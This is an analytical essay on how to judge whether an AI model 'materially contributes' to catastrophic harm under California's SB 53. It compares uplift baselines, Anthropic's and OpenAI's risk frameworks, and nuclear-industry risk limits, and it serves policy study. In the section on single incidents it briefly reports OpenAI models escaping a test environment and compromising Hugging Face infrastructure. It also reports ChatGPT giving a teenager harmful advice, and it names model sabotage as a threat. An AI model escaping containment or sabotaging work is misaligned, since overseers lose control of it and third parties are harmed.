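An estimate of deaths from AI-assisted attacks doesn't show how many of those deaths the AI caused, because an attacker might have succeeded anyway with a textbook, an older model or another company's product. To isolate the model's contribution, an evaluator has to compare what happened, or is likely to happen, with what would have happened without the model. Nobody can observe that alternative, a difficulty known as the counterfactual problem.

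In Righetti's scenario, expected deaths from epidemics rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If every attacker used a model, all 14,000 deaths would involve a model's help, but about 2,000 would have happened without it.

Without the model, the attacker might also have committed a different crime. Suppose someone kills 60 people with a chemical weapon that a model helped to make, but would otherwise have killed 20 people with a gun. The model's help then added 40 deaths. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic writes that the damage attributable to AI would depend on how much the AI helped and "what the threat actor's alternative course of action would have looked like". Anthropic can imagine cases in which AI's role is significant, but it does not estimate what share of the damage would be attributable to AI.

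### Two comparisons in one statute

A developer could read "materially contribute" in California's SB 53 to mean that the harm would have been less likely or smaller without the model. The phrase could also mean that the model did a substantial part of the work, regardless of what else the attacker could have used. The two readings usually give the same answer. They differ when the attacker had an equally good substitute, because the model then did a substantial part of the work but made little difference to the harm.

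It is also unclear which alternatives we should assume people would have without the model. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the contribution comes from one developer's activities with "a frontier model". This suggests comparing the actual world with one that lacks that developer's model but has everyone else's. By that comparison, a model that only matches its competitors would contribute little.

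By contrast, the exclusion for public information applies only if the information is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model", so an evaluator has to ignore every foundation model, including free ones that anyone can download. A developer can't use the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. It could still argue, under the main definition, that its release contributed nothing material because the rival's chatbot was already available. The statute does not settle whether that argument would work.

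The exclusion also doesn't match the comparison in an uplift study. It depends on whether information is accessible, while a control group with internet access shows whether people find and use it. If a crucial paper is online but nobody in the control group finds it, the study would measure uplift from information that the statute may exclude. But if a model combines public facts from fifty papers into a single plan, that plan may not exist anywhere in a "substantially similar form", so the exclusion might not apply. The statute doesn't specify whether a web page written by AI counts as a source other than a model.

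The most natural reading of the 50-person threshold counts everyone killed or seriously injured in the incident, so the chemical attack above, with 60 deaths, would exceed it. An uplift estimate would attribute only 40 deaths to the model, and a developer who compared that figure with the threshold would conclude that the attack fell below it.

### Five baselines

Developers and researchers use at least five baselines for a model's effect.

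| Baseline | Examples of its use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Active Site's laboratory trial | Search engines and web pages now contain AI output |
| Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI's threshold for help to novices with known weapons | Hard to recreate in a trial |
| Best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic's threshold for new weapons | Treats the help those models gave as normal |
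| Other models on the market | Anthropic's marginal risk | Uplift shrinks as competitors catch up |
| No AI at all | SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks | Defenders would lack AI too |

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. People with Opus 4 scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 42% for people with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% for the control group. Opus 4 therefore had an uplift of about 2.5 over the control group but 1.5 over Sonnet 4. Compared with an equally good model from another company, its uplift would be 1, which means no improvement. These ratios are rough, since Anthropic gives margins of 13 and 11 percentage points for the two models' scores.

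A test threshold for triggering safeguards also makes sense only with the baseline it was meant for. Anthropic associated its stronger safeguards with a 2.8-fold uplift. People using Opus 4 would have had to score 118% to show that much uplift over people using Sonnet 4.

OpenAI gives its closest attention to a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. In its separate governance framework, OpenAI uses two baselines for chemical and biological weapons. It compares a model with public information or search engines in tier 1, but with the tools of 2021 in tier 2. Because search engines have improved since 2021, a model could fit both descriptions.

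Anthropic has also recently added a date for comparison. In April, the test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors to obtain and use new weapons, with no alternative specified for comparison. By July, the test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was whether a model could replace rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for example if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

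The new wording may have changed which models cross the threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for new weapons, although it thought the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That sounds close to the April version's wording, "significantly help".

A company that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If five releases in a row each raise attackers' success rate by 25%, the rate roughly triples (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05), though each increase may look immaterial on its own. Comparing every model with a baseline from a fixed date avoids this problem. But eventually every new model exceeds that baseline by a wide margin, and the comparison no longer helps to distinguish between them.

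### An invented example with two equal models

Suppose companies A and B are the only sellers of AI models and their models are equally capable. The figures in this example are invented.

| Models on sale | Yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2% |
| Only A's | 1.1% |
| Only B's | 1.1% |
| Both | 1.2% |

If company A withdrew its model, nearly all the attackers would switch to company B's, and the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points. The same would happen if only B withdrew. If both withdrew, the risk would fall by 1.0 point. The separate effects add up to 0.2 points, so if each company counts only the effect of its own withdrawal, neither counts the remaining 0.8 points.

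The order of release matters too. If A launched first, its model raised the risk by 0.9 points, and B's model later added 0.1. Once B had launched, A could also describe its own contribution as 0.1 points, even though its model had not changed and the total risk had risen slightly.

A participation test counts every attack that involves A's model, including some that would have happened anyway. If every attacker uses one of the models and half choose A's, the yearly chance of a deadly attack involving A's model is 0.6%. If a regulator treated anything above 0.5 percentage points as material, A's model would be over the limit on this test and when compared with a world without AI, but far below it when compared with the existing market.

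### Several sufficient causes in law

Courts face a version of this problem after accidents, and usually begin with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test gives a strange result when several causes are each sufficient. In the textbook case, two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the test, neither person caused the loss, because the house would have burned anyway. American courts have generally refused to let both escape responsibility for that reason, and treat each fire as a cause.

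The closest AI equivalent is an attacker who gets complete instructions from both A's model and B's. By analogy with the fires, both models would count as causes, even though removing just one would have changed nothing.

Perhaps more often, an attacker would use one model while the other was merely available. Lawyers tend to treat this case differently, because only one of the possible causes operated. For example, someone who shoots a traveller on the way to a plane that later crashes has still killed the traveller. On that reasoning, if an attacker relied on A's model, it contributed to the attack even though the attacker could have used B's, and B's model contributed nothing.

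Both analogies support the participation reading of "materially contribute" over a strict comparison with the market. But they are only analogies. SB 53 requires developers to assess and disclose risks, and does not adopt the but-for test or the exception for several sufficient causes. New York's original RAISE Act had a causation test, but the legislature removed it when it adopted California's definition.

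Harm is also harder to attribute to a model before release than after an attack. After an attack, a court may be able to find out which model the attacker used. A developer about to release a model has to consider many possible attackers, who might use its model, a rival's, several at once or none. The developer would need to forecast what share of attackers would use its model for a participation test, or how many would switch if its model were unavailable for a test based on difference, and capability evaluations don't measure either quantity.

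### Anthropic's marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic's risk reports address the choice of baseline by giving two assessments. *Marginal risk* is the risk that the company's systems add to that from other developers' systems. *Absolute risk* is the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the invented example, A's marginal risk is 0.1 points, while the absolute risk is 1.0 point. Absolute risk does not measure the real industry's risk, because some developers may have much weaker safeguards.

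Mowshowitz is glad that the August 2026 report covers both marginal and absolute risk. But the ratings can conceal the difference between them. In February, Anthropic rated marginal and absolute risk the same for known chemical and biological weapons, and likewise for automated research, so readers can't tell whether the absolute risk was about equal to the marginal risk or ten times as high.

The distinction became more important when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment limited absolute risk, and it applied whether or not other companies did the same.

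Anthropic now says that it cannot promise this alone. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

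But every developer can make the same argument. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the invented example, A and B each regard the other's model as unavoidable, so both keep selling, although together they could prevent most of the risk. A company that has dropped its promise to wait for safeguards also has less reason to finish them quickly. To address this weaker incentive, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself against them.

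Anthropic itself describes the first problem as one of collective action. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether it is good enough. Until then, it has set itself rules for using the marginal argument. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on a comparison with competitors, it has to publish that comparison, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. GovAI sees the reports as a way for the company to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptable. The rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument without disclosing it, but they don't limit how much risk the argument can justify.

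The policy keeps some promises to delay models that could automate AI research, and these promises also depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. Neither promise covers a close race against a company with weak safeguards, which is the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy.

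Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the six-week delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The pause is evidence that a company can slow down alone even without a binding commitment. But six weeks is short, and a company facing stronger competition might decide differently.

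### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. In the invented example, if B's model answered every dangerous request, A could block all such requests to its own model and still prevent few attacks.

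If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

Critics objected when OpenAI published the clause in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company. He thought the clause showed that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

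OpenAI anticipated this objection and wrote in its framework that it would stay more protective than the competitor to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." That condition would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the minimum level of protection would still fall whenever a less careful developer released a dangerous model. The condition on overall risk may offer little protection, because once an equivalent model is available, almost any change to OpenAI's safeguards could look insignificant. How well these conditions work therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI publishes enough for outsiders to check its comparison.

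OpenAI has now reached a level of capability that the clause covers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it required stronger safeguards. Other developers could then treat Astra as part of their own baseline. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

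A company that relaxed its safeguards because of a rival's release might still have to assess the same danger under SB 53, because the law's exclusion for public information doesn't count what other models provide.

### What an uplift figure would have to specify

For an uplift figure to bear on SB 53, an evaluator would have to state at least the following:

- what people without the model could use, from what date, and whether that included other AI models and their safeguards;
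- whether the comparison removes one model, all of the developer's models or every foundation model;
- how much of the model's help was information that people could have found publicly in a similar form;
- what attackers would probably do if the model were unavailable, including switching to another model or another kind of attack;
- whether the resulting estimate covers all casualties in an incident or only the additional ones;
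- how large a contribution the evaluator counts as material, and why.

The evaluator could measure some of these things in a trial, for instance by adding a group that uses a competitor's model. Deciding what to remove and what "material" means requires legal judgement. If the evaluator states those decisions, a regulator could at least recalculate the result under a different interpretation.

Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Opus 4 falls short even on the first item, because it is unclear whether the control group could use other companies' chatbots. Anthropic writes that the group could use the internet "but not our models". If the group could use other chatbots, the figure is closer to a comparison with those chatbots than with the internet alone, and the uplift over a world without AI could be larger.

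## Which harms are added together before comparison with the threshold?

An evaluator who could isolate a model's share of the harm would still have to decide which harms to add together before comparing the total with 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 counts harm from one incident at a time, whereas Righetti's and SaferAI's risk models give yearly totals. The law also keeps casualties and property damage separate and doesn't specify whether to combine the risks from different routes to harm, different models or different developers.

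### Equal averages, different chances of disaster

Suppose models A and B each cause an average of 100 deaths a year. Model A contributes to 100 incidents every year, each of which kills one person. Model B has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and otherwise causes no deaths.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
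| Yearly chance that a single incident kills more than 50 people | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of such an incident within ten years | 0% | 9.6% |
| Yearly chance that total deaths exceed 50 | 100% | 1% |

Only model B can exceed a legal threshold of 50 deaths per incident. If the threshold applied to total deaths per year instead, model A would exceed it every year and model B about once a century.

Rare large incidents can greatly raise the chance of exceeding the threshold while barely changing average deaths, so estimating the average isn't enough. If a model contributes to *n* independent incidents a year, and each has a chance *q* of killing more than 50 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose each of model A's incidents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 60 people instead of one. Its expected deaths would rise only from 100 to about 106 a year, but its yearly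 chance of exceeding the threshold would rise from zero to about 9.5%.

Exceedance probability is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure how far the harm goes past the threshold. The altered model A is more than nine times as likely as model B to exceed 50 deaths, but its worst incident kills 60 people, while model B's kills 10,000.

Murray and colleagues estimate expected yearly damage, though they acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Their yearly total for ransomware against small companies could exceed $1 billion even if the chance of any single attack doing so were close to zero, because a successful attack costs about $0.8 million on average.

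### When a campaign counts as one incident

That conclusion depends on treating each victim as a separate incident. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, in which an attacker tries to reach hundreds or thousands of targets, from an attack, which has one target. SB 53 doesn't make this distinction or define "incident".

NotPetya, the computer worm of June 2017, shows how much it matters which harms are added together. SB 53 would not have covered it because it involved no AI, but its losses are unusually well known. The worm began as an attack on Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The Cipher Brief calls it "one single cyber event" and puts the total damage at more than $10 billion.

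The losses of individual companies were much smaller. CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* gives early figures of $310 million for the drug company Merck and $300 million for FedEx. The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million, according to Fortune (2018). One later estimate put Merck's loss at about $870 million, and the figure in the company's lawsuit against its property insurers was $1.4 billion. NotPetya's damage was about ten times California's threshold if it counts as one incident, but if each company's loss is a separate incident, only Merck's of these three could have reached the threshold, and only on the highest figure.

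It seems more natural to count NotPetya as one incident, because the same program spread from network to network without the attackers having to choose each victim. California's drafters removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53, which suggests that they didn't want to add up a series of connected attacks. But a worm that spreads by itself is more like one attack with many victims than a series.

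AI agents could make the distinction harder to apply. Suppose someone gives an agent a single instruction to extort money from hospitals, and over six weeks it breaks into 500 of them, choosing each target and method itself. If each hospital loses $3 million, the total is $1.5 billion. A court would probably find one incident if it focused on the instruction, but might find 500 if it focused on the break-ins.

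A court could also ask whether the same attacker carried out the attacks, but that can take a long time to establish. The British and American governments officially attributed NotPetya to Russia almost eight months after the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. A developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives chemical weapons lower priority than biological weapons, partly because attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe. Authorities would then have chances to detect the attackers before the harm reached that scale. Ten attacks that each killed or seriously injured 30 people would cause 300 casualties, but no single incident would exceed California's threshold.

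However, Anthropic is considering a much larger catastrophe than SB 53's threshold requires. One chemical attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would exceed that threshold, so Anthropic's reasoning doesn't show that the risk from a single chemical attack is too small to matter under the law.

### Property damage and economic loss

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts deaths and serious injuries together toward one threshold and property damage toward another. It joins the two thresholds with "or", so an incident with 40 casualties and $900 million in property damage meets neither.

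Risk models often convert all harms into one unit. Murray and colleagues use dollars, although they note that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths when attackers target critical infrastructure. If a total includes a dollar value for deaths, an evaluator has to subtract it before comparing the rest with the $1 billion property threshold. The death and property thresholds are also not equivalent in dollars. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses, 51 deaths come to about $446 million, less than half the property threshold.

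"Economic damage" is also broader than damage to property. Maersk's spending was for replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, which clearly counts as property damage. CSHub reports that Merck's early figure consisted of $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in other costs. It is unclear whether lost sales count under SB 53, and leaving them out would reduce Merck's figure by 44%.

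If the same proportion applied to all of NotPetya's victims, which is only a guess, $5.6 billion of the $10 billion would remain. The definition of an incident therefore matters more for NotPetya than the definition of property. The WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in total damage, so leaving out even a small amount of lost sales could put it below the threshold.

Excluding lost share value can matter just as much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. If lost share value counted, a minor breach at a $200 billion company could exceed the threshold if the news made its shares fall by 1%, a loss of $2 billion to shareholders.

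The next table divides up the losses from an invented cyberattack on several companies.

| Loss | Amount | Counts under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing destroyed equipment | $400 million | Yes |
| Ransoms and restoring systems | $500 million | Unclear |
| Lost sales | $400 million | Unclear |
| Fall in share value | $700 million | No |
| Total | $2 billion | Between $400 million and $1.3 billion |

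The amount of damage from this attack that counts could be less than $500 million, even if a report put the "economic damage" at $2 billion, well above the threshold. The $2 billion may also count some losses twice, since share prices fall partly because investors expect lower sales.

Published forecasts have the same limitation. A study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the risk modelling company Cyence estimated average economic losses from major global cyberattacks at $4.6 billion to $121 billion (reported in Fortune, 2017). At the lower figure, an attack would exceed California's threshold only if at least 22% of the loss was property damage.

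For pandemics, the difference between economic and property damage is even larger. Anthropic cites a United Nations forecast that COVID-19 would reduce output by nearly $8.5 trillion over two years, and an estimate of $16 trillion in costs to the United States, which includes a monetary value for illness and death. Little of either amount is damage to property. The distinction hardly matters for a pandemic, which would exceed the casualty threshold anyway, but many cyberattacks kill nobody, so whether they cross a harm threshold may depend on how property is defined.

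### Several low risks can add up

Suppose a developer identifies four ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, each with a yearly probability of 0.3%, and accepts any yearly probability below 1%. Each risk is below the limit on its own. But if the four are independent, the chance that at least one occurs in a year is 1 − 0.997⁴, or about 1.2%, which is above the limit.

The combined probability depends on how the risks are related. If the four risks can only happen together, for instance because they all require the same safeguard to fail, the chance of at least one is still 0.3%. If no two can happen in the same year, it is 1.2%. Expected harms are averages, so they can be added whether or not the risks are related. But when risks tend to occur together, the worst years are worse, and one failure could cause several kinds of harm in the same incident.

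One risk can also increase another. The sabotage threat that Anthropic describes consists largely of actions by a model that make other catastrophes more likely. If an evaluator included the effect of sabotage in the estimates for those catastrophes and then added sabotage as a separate risk, they would count some of the harm twice.

SaferAI's cyber scenarios overlap in a similar way. In one, criminals steal passwords and sell them to others, who may use them for ransomware attacks. Most of the damage happens in those later attacks, which may also belong to the ransomware scenarios, so adding all nine scenarios could count the same loss twice. The sum would also leave out many kinds of attack, because Murray and colleagues often had to narrow scenarios to estimate them more accurately. They suggest linking scenarios and say that covering much more of the total risk would require many more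 models.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to combine them. Other industries combine risks in several ways. One is a weighted sum that gives more importance to the most relevant hazards. Another accepts an increase in one risk if other risks fall by at least as much. It is unclear how well these methods suit AI, since a developer would have to weigh cyber losses against deaths, manipulation and violations of rights. Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall.

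Anthropic's February report doesn't give a combined rating for its four threats. One would be hard to derive from verbal ratings alone, because four "low" risks could add up to either "low" or "medium".

### Adding up models and developers

The risk summaries that SB 53 requires developers to publish cover one model at a time, so a company with ten models on the market could report a 0.2% yearly risk for each. If the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 2%. It would probably be lower in practice, because many attackers would use only the strongest model, but the ten reports don't contain enough information to calculate it.

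Some assessments cover more than one model. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of their "frontier models", normally every three months. Anthropic's risk reports cover all the company's models, including those it runs only internally.

Adding up risk across the market is harder still. An attacker might use one company's model to find a weakness and another's to exploit it, so both companies could count the same attack in their estimates. Estimates of marginal risk can instead leave out most of the risk that companies create together, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total could then rise unnoticed.

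The state laws don't require anyone to combine developers' estimates into a total for the market. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with combined, anonymous information about critical safety incidents. The report could reveal a pattern across companies, but only in incidents that have already happened and were serious enough to report.

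### For and against a single-incident rule

A threshold for a single incident is easier to enforce than one for a yearly total. After a disaster, investigators can count the casualties and examine what the model did. To prove that a model contributed to 50 deaths over a year, they might need to investigate dozens of unrelated cases and work out what would have happened in each case without the model.

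A yearly total would also depend heavily on a product's popularity. If a chatbot had 500 million users and contributed to one death a year for every 10 million of them, it would contribute to 50 deaths a year. An equally safe chatbot with 5 million users would probably contribute to none. The single-incident rule better separates unusually dangerous models from widely used ones. Treating sudden disasters differently also makes practical sense, because people can respond to a series of small harms before the total becomes very large.

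A narrow rule may also attract broader political support. In a Lawfare commentary, a writer who is generally sceptical of AI regulation argues that even sceptics accept the need for targeted rules on catastrophic risk. But the writer complains that some sceptics still oppose the actual bills, so a narrow scope doesn't guarantee support.

Clear limits can also encourage companies to stay just below them, a concern Brookings reports about SB 53's limits on computing power and revenue. A developer can't control the size of a disaster that precisely. But as long as "single incident" is undefined, it can choose how to divide predicted harm into incidents, which makes the rule less clear than it looks.

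The main objection is that the rule leaves out harm spread over many events. If models committed 100,000 thefts of $20,000 each, victims would lose $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues point out that harm often comes from a system's behaviour over many uses. They cite the suicide of a 16-year-old in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice. A thousand such deaths would probably count as a thousand incidents, and SB 53's list of model conduct might not cover them anyway.

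Smaller incidents can also be warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told European regulators about the incident. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Under California's SB 53, loss of control is itself grounds for a report only if it causes death or bodily injury.

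As a compromise, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted the harm from several related cyberattacks together. That rule would probably cover the agent that attacked 500 hospitals, but not thefts by unconnected people using the same model. Lawmakers who revived it would still need to define "related", for example by requiring a common attacker, a common instruction or the same malicious program.

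## How do other hazardous industries set and check numeric limits?

Nuclear and aviation regulators limit how often an accident of a given severity may happen over a given amount of use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects any system failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours.

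No practical test could confirm rates this low, so engineers calculate them from the failure rates of parts. Neither regulator accepts the calculation alone as proof of safety, and both exclude sabotage from it. That exclusion matters for AI because much of the harm that AI laws address would be deliberate.

### Reactors before 1975

A 1954 law required the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress did not define the phrase. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed for calculating the overall risk from the main type of US reactor until 1975. Engineers instead assumed that certain severe accidents would happen, made pessimistic assumptions about them and designed plants to contain the consequences. This approach did not produce an estimate of the remaining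 risk.

Nuclear experts proposed limits before anyone could check them. In 1967 F.R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested a limit of one serious accident per million years of reactor operation, and defined "serious" by the radiation dose people would receive. Three years later the regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same frequency for an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. This limit was more lenient because less harmful accidents no longer counted.

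### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full calculation of the risk from nuclear reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, led a team of about 60 people for three years. They had to estimate the risk because none of the roughly 50 commercial plants then operating in the United States had had an accident that released much radioactivity.

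Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, has five main steps:

1. Start with a first failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and draw an "event tree" that branches according to whether each safety system then works.
2. For each safety system, draw a "fault tree" that works backwards from its failure to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it.
3. Use failure rates for those parts to calculate how often the whole system would fail, even if it never has.
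4. Combine the probabilities along each branch to get the chance and size of a radioactive release.
5. Use weather and population data to convert releases into deaths, injuries and property damage.

The reactor team worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The table shows some of the results. It gives the chance for 100 plants because the team expected about that many to be operating by 1980. SaferAI's risk models for cyberattacks borrow from this approach but replace most of the component data with expert judgement.

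| Outcome | Yearly chance per plant | Yearly chance for 100 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| About $1 billion in property damage | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

These are exceedance probabilities, the kind of figure needed to apply a threshold of 50 deaths. The table implies that the chance of more than 50 early deaths was between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 10 million per plant per year. Most core melts would have killed nobody, because a large release also required the containment building to fail early, and many deaths required unfavourable weather and a large population nearby.

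The results also depended on which harms the team counted. The death figures cover only people who would die within about a year. Rasmussen's team expected about ten times as many people to need medical attention, so an accident with five early deaths could cause about 55 casualties, including the deaths. They estimated later cancers separately. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

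The study made no judgement about whether these risks were acceptable. Rasmussen's team thought that a broader part of society should decide that.

### Why the NRC disowned the summary

The study's executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. It gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, so the chance of a core melt might be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

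After a congressman questioned the summary, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the general method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The study had too little data on some failures, used some questionable statistics, and could not properly quantify the risk of a single cause disabling several systems at once. Interviewed on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

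*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the central figures, drawing on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. It argued that the figures were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Even if correct, this did not answer Lewis's main criticism, which was about the range around the figures.

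In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the results to compare designs or find the most important accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. They also needed adequate data before estimating the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail.

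Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A small coolant leak and operator error contributed to the accident, and the study had identified both as important causes of a meltdown. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, credits the accident with rescuing the method, because the official inquiries that followed recommended using it more.

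The accident supported the study's account of how a meltdown could happen more than its estimate of how often one would. US plants had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975, and probably about 400 by the time of the accident. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years was about 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was about 10%. The accident was therefore some evidence that the central estimate was too low, though one accident can't establish the true rate.

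### From safety goals to a core-damage benchmark

In 1986, after several years of drafts and trials, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical objectives for the risk of death from nuclear plants. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC reasoned that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about a risk that low.

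The *Reactor Safety Study* used 1969 figures to estimate that the average American had a 1 in 1,600 chance of dying in an accident each year. At that rate, the first objective would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. The NRC compares the mean estimate with these objectives. The mean gives more weight to unlikely but very bad outcomes than the median, which Righetti uses for epidemics.

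The objectives limit the risk to individuals but not the total number of deaths. A plant near a city and one in a desert could expose each neighbour to the same risk, but an accident near the city could kill far more people. Experts had proposed limits on total deaths, and the advisory committee wanted to give extra weight to rare accidents that killed many people. The NRC adopted neither idea as a numerical objective.

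It also set no limit on property damage, although the company General Atomic had proposed one in 1981. The proposed limit was a line on a graph, along which the permitted frequency fell in proportion as the damage rose. The line was consistent with insurance at the time, when insurers would cover up to about $300 million for an accident with a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000. A line through that point would allow a $1 billion accident about once in 333,000 years.

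Calculating deaths requires information about weather, population and evacuation as well as the reactor. The NRC also uses a simpler measure, core-damage frequency, which depends mainly on the plant. In 1990 the commissioners called a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules meant to prevent accidents. One hundred reactors exactly at the benchmark would average one damaged core per century between them.

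Core-damage frequency serves much the same purpose as the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues would derive from risk thresholds. It is easier to check than the number of deaths, and the NRC's advisers insisted that each simpler measure be consistent with the higher-level goal it supports. OpenAI has not published a comparable link between its capability tiers and the number of deaths they are meant to prevent.

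Such a link can be hard to define. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". NRC staff tried for several years to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commission let them stop. They turned instead to core-damage frequency and the chance that containment fails after core damage, which was to be no more than 1 in 10. Together, the two targets allow a containment failure after core damage about once per 100,000 reactor-years.

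To get its licence, a plant has to comply with detailed rules on matters such as design, construction, testing and maintenance, rather than meet these numbers. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether the rules are good enough. Under the guidelines, for instance, a proposed safety improvement has a clearly substantial benefit if it would reduce core-damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

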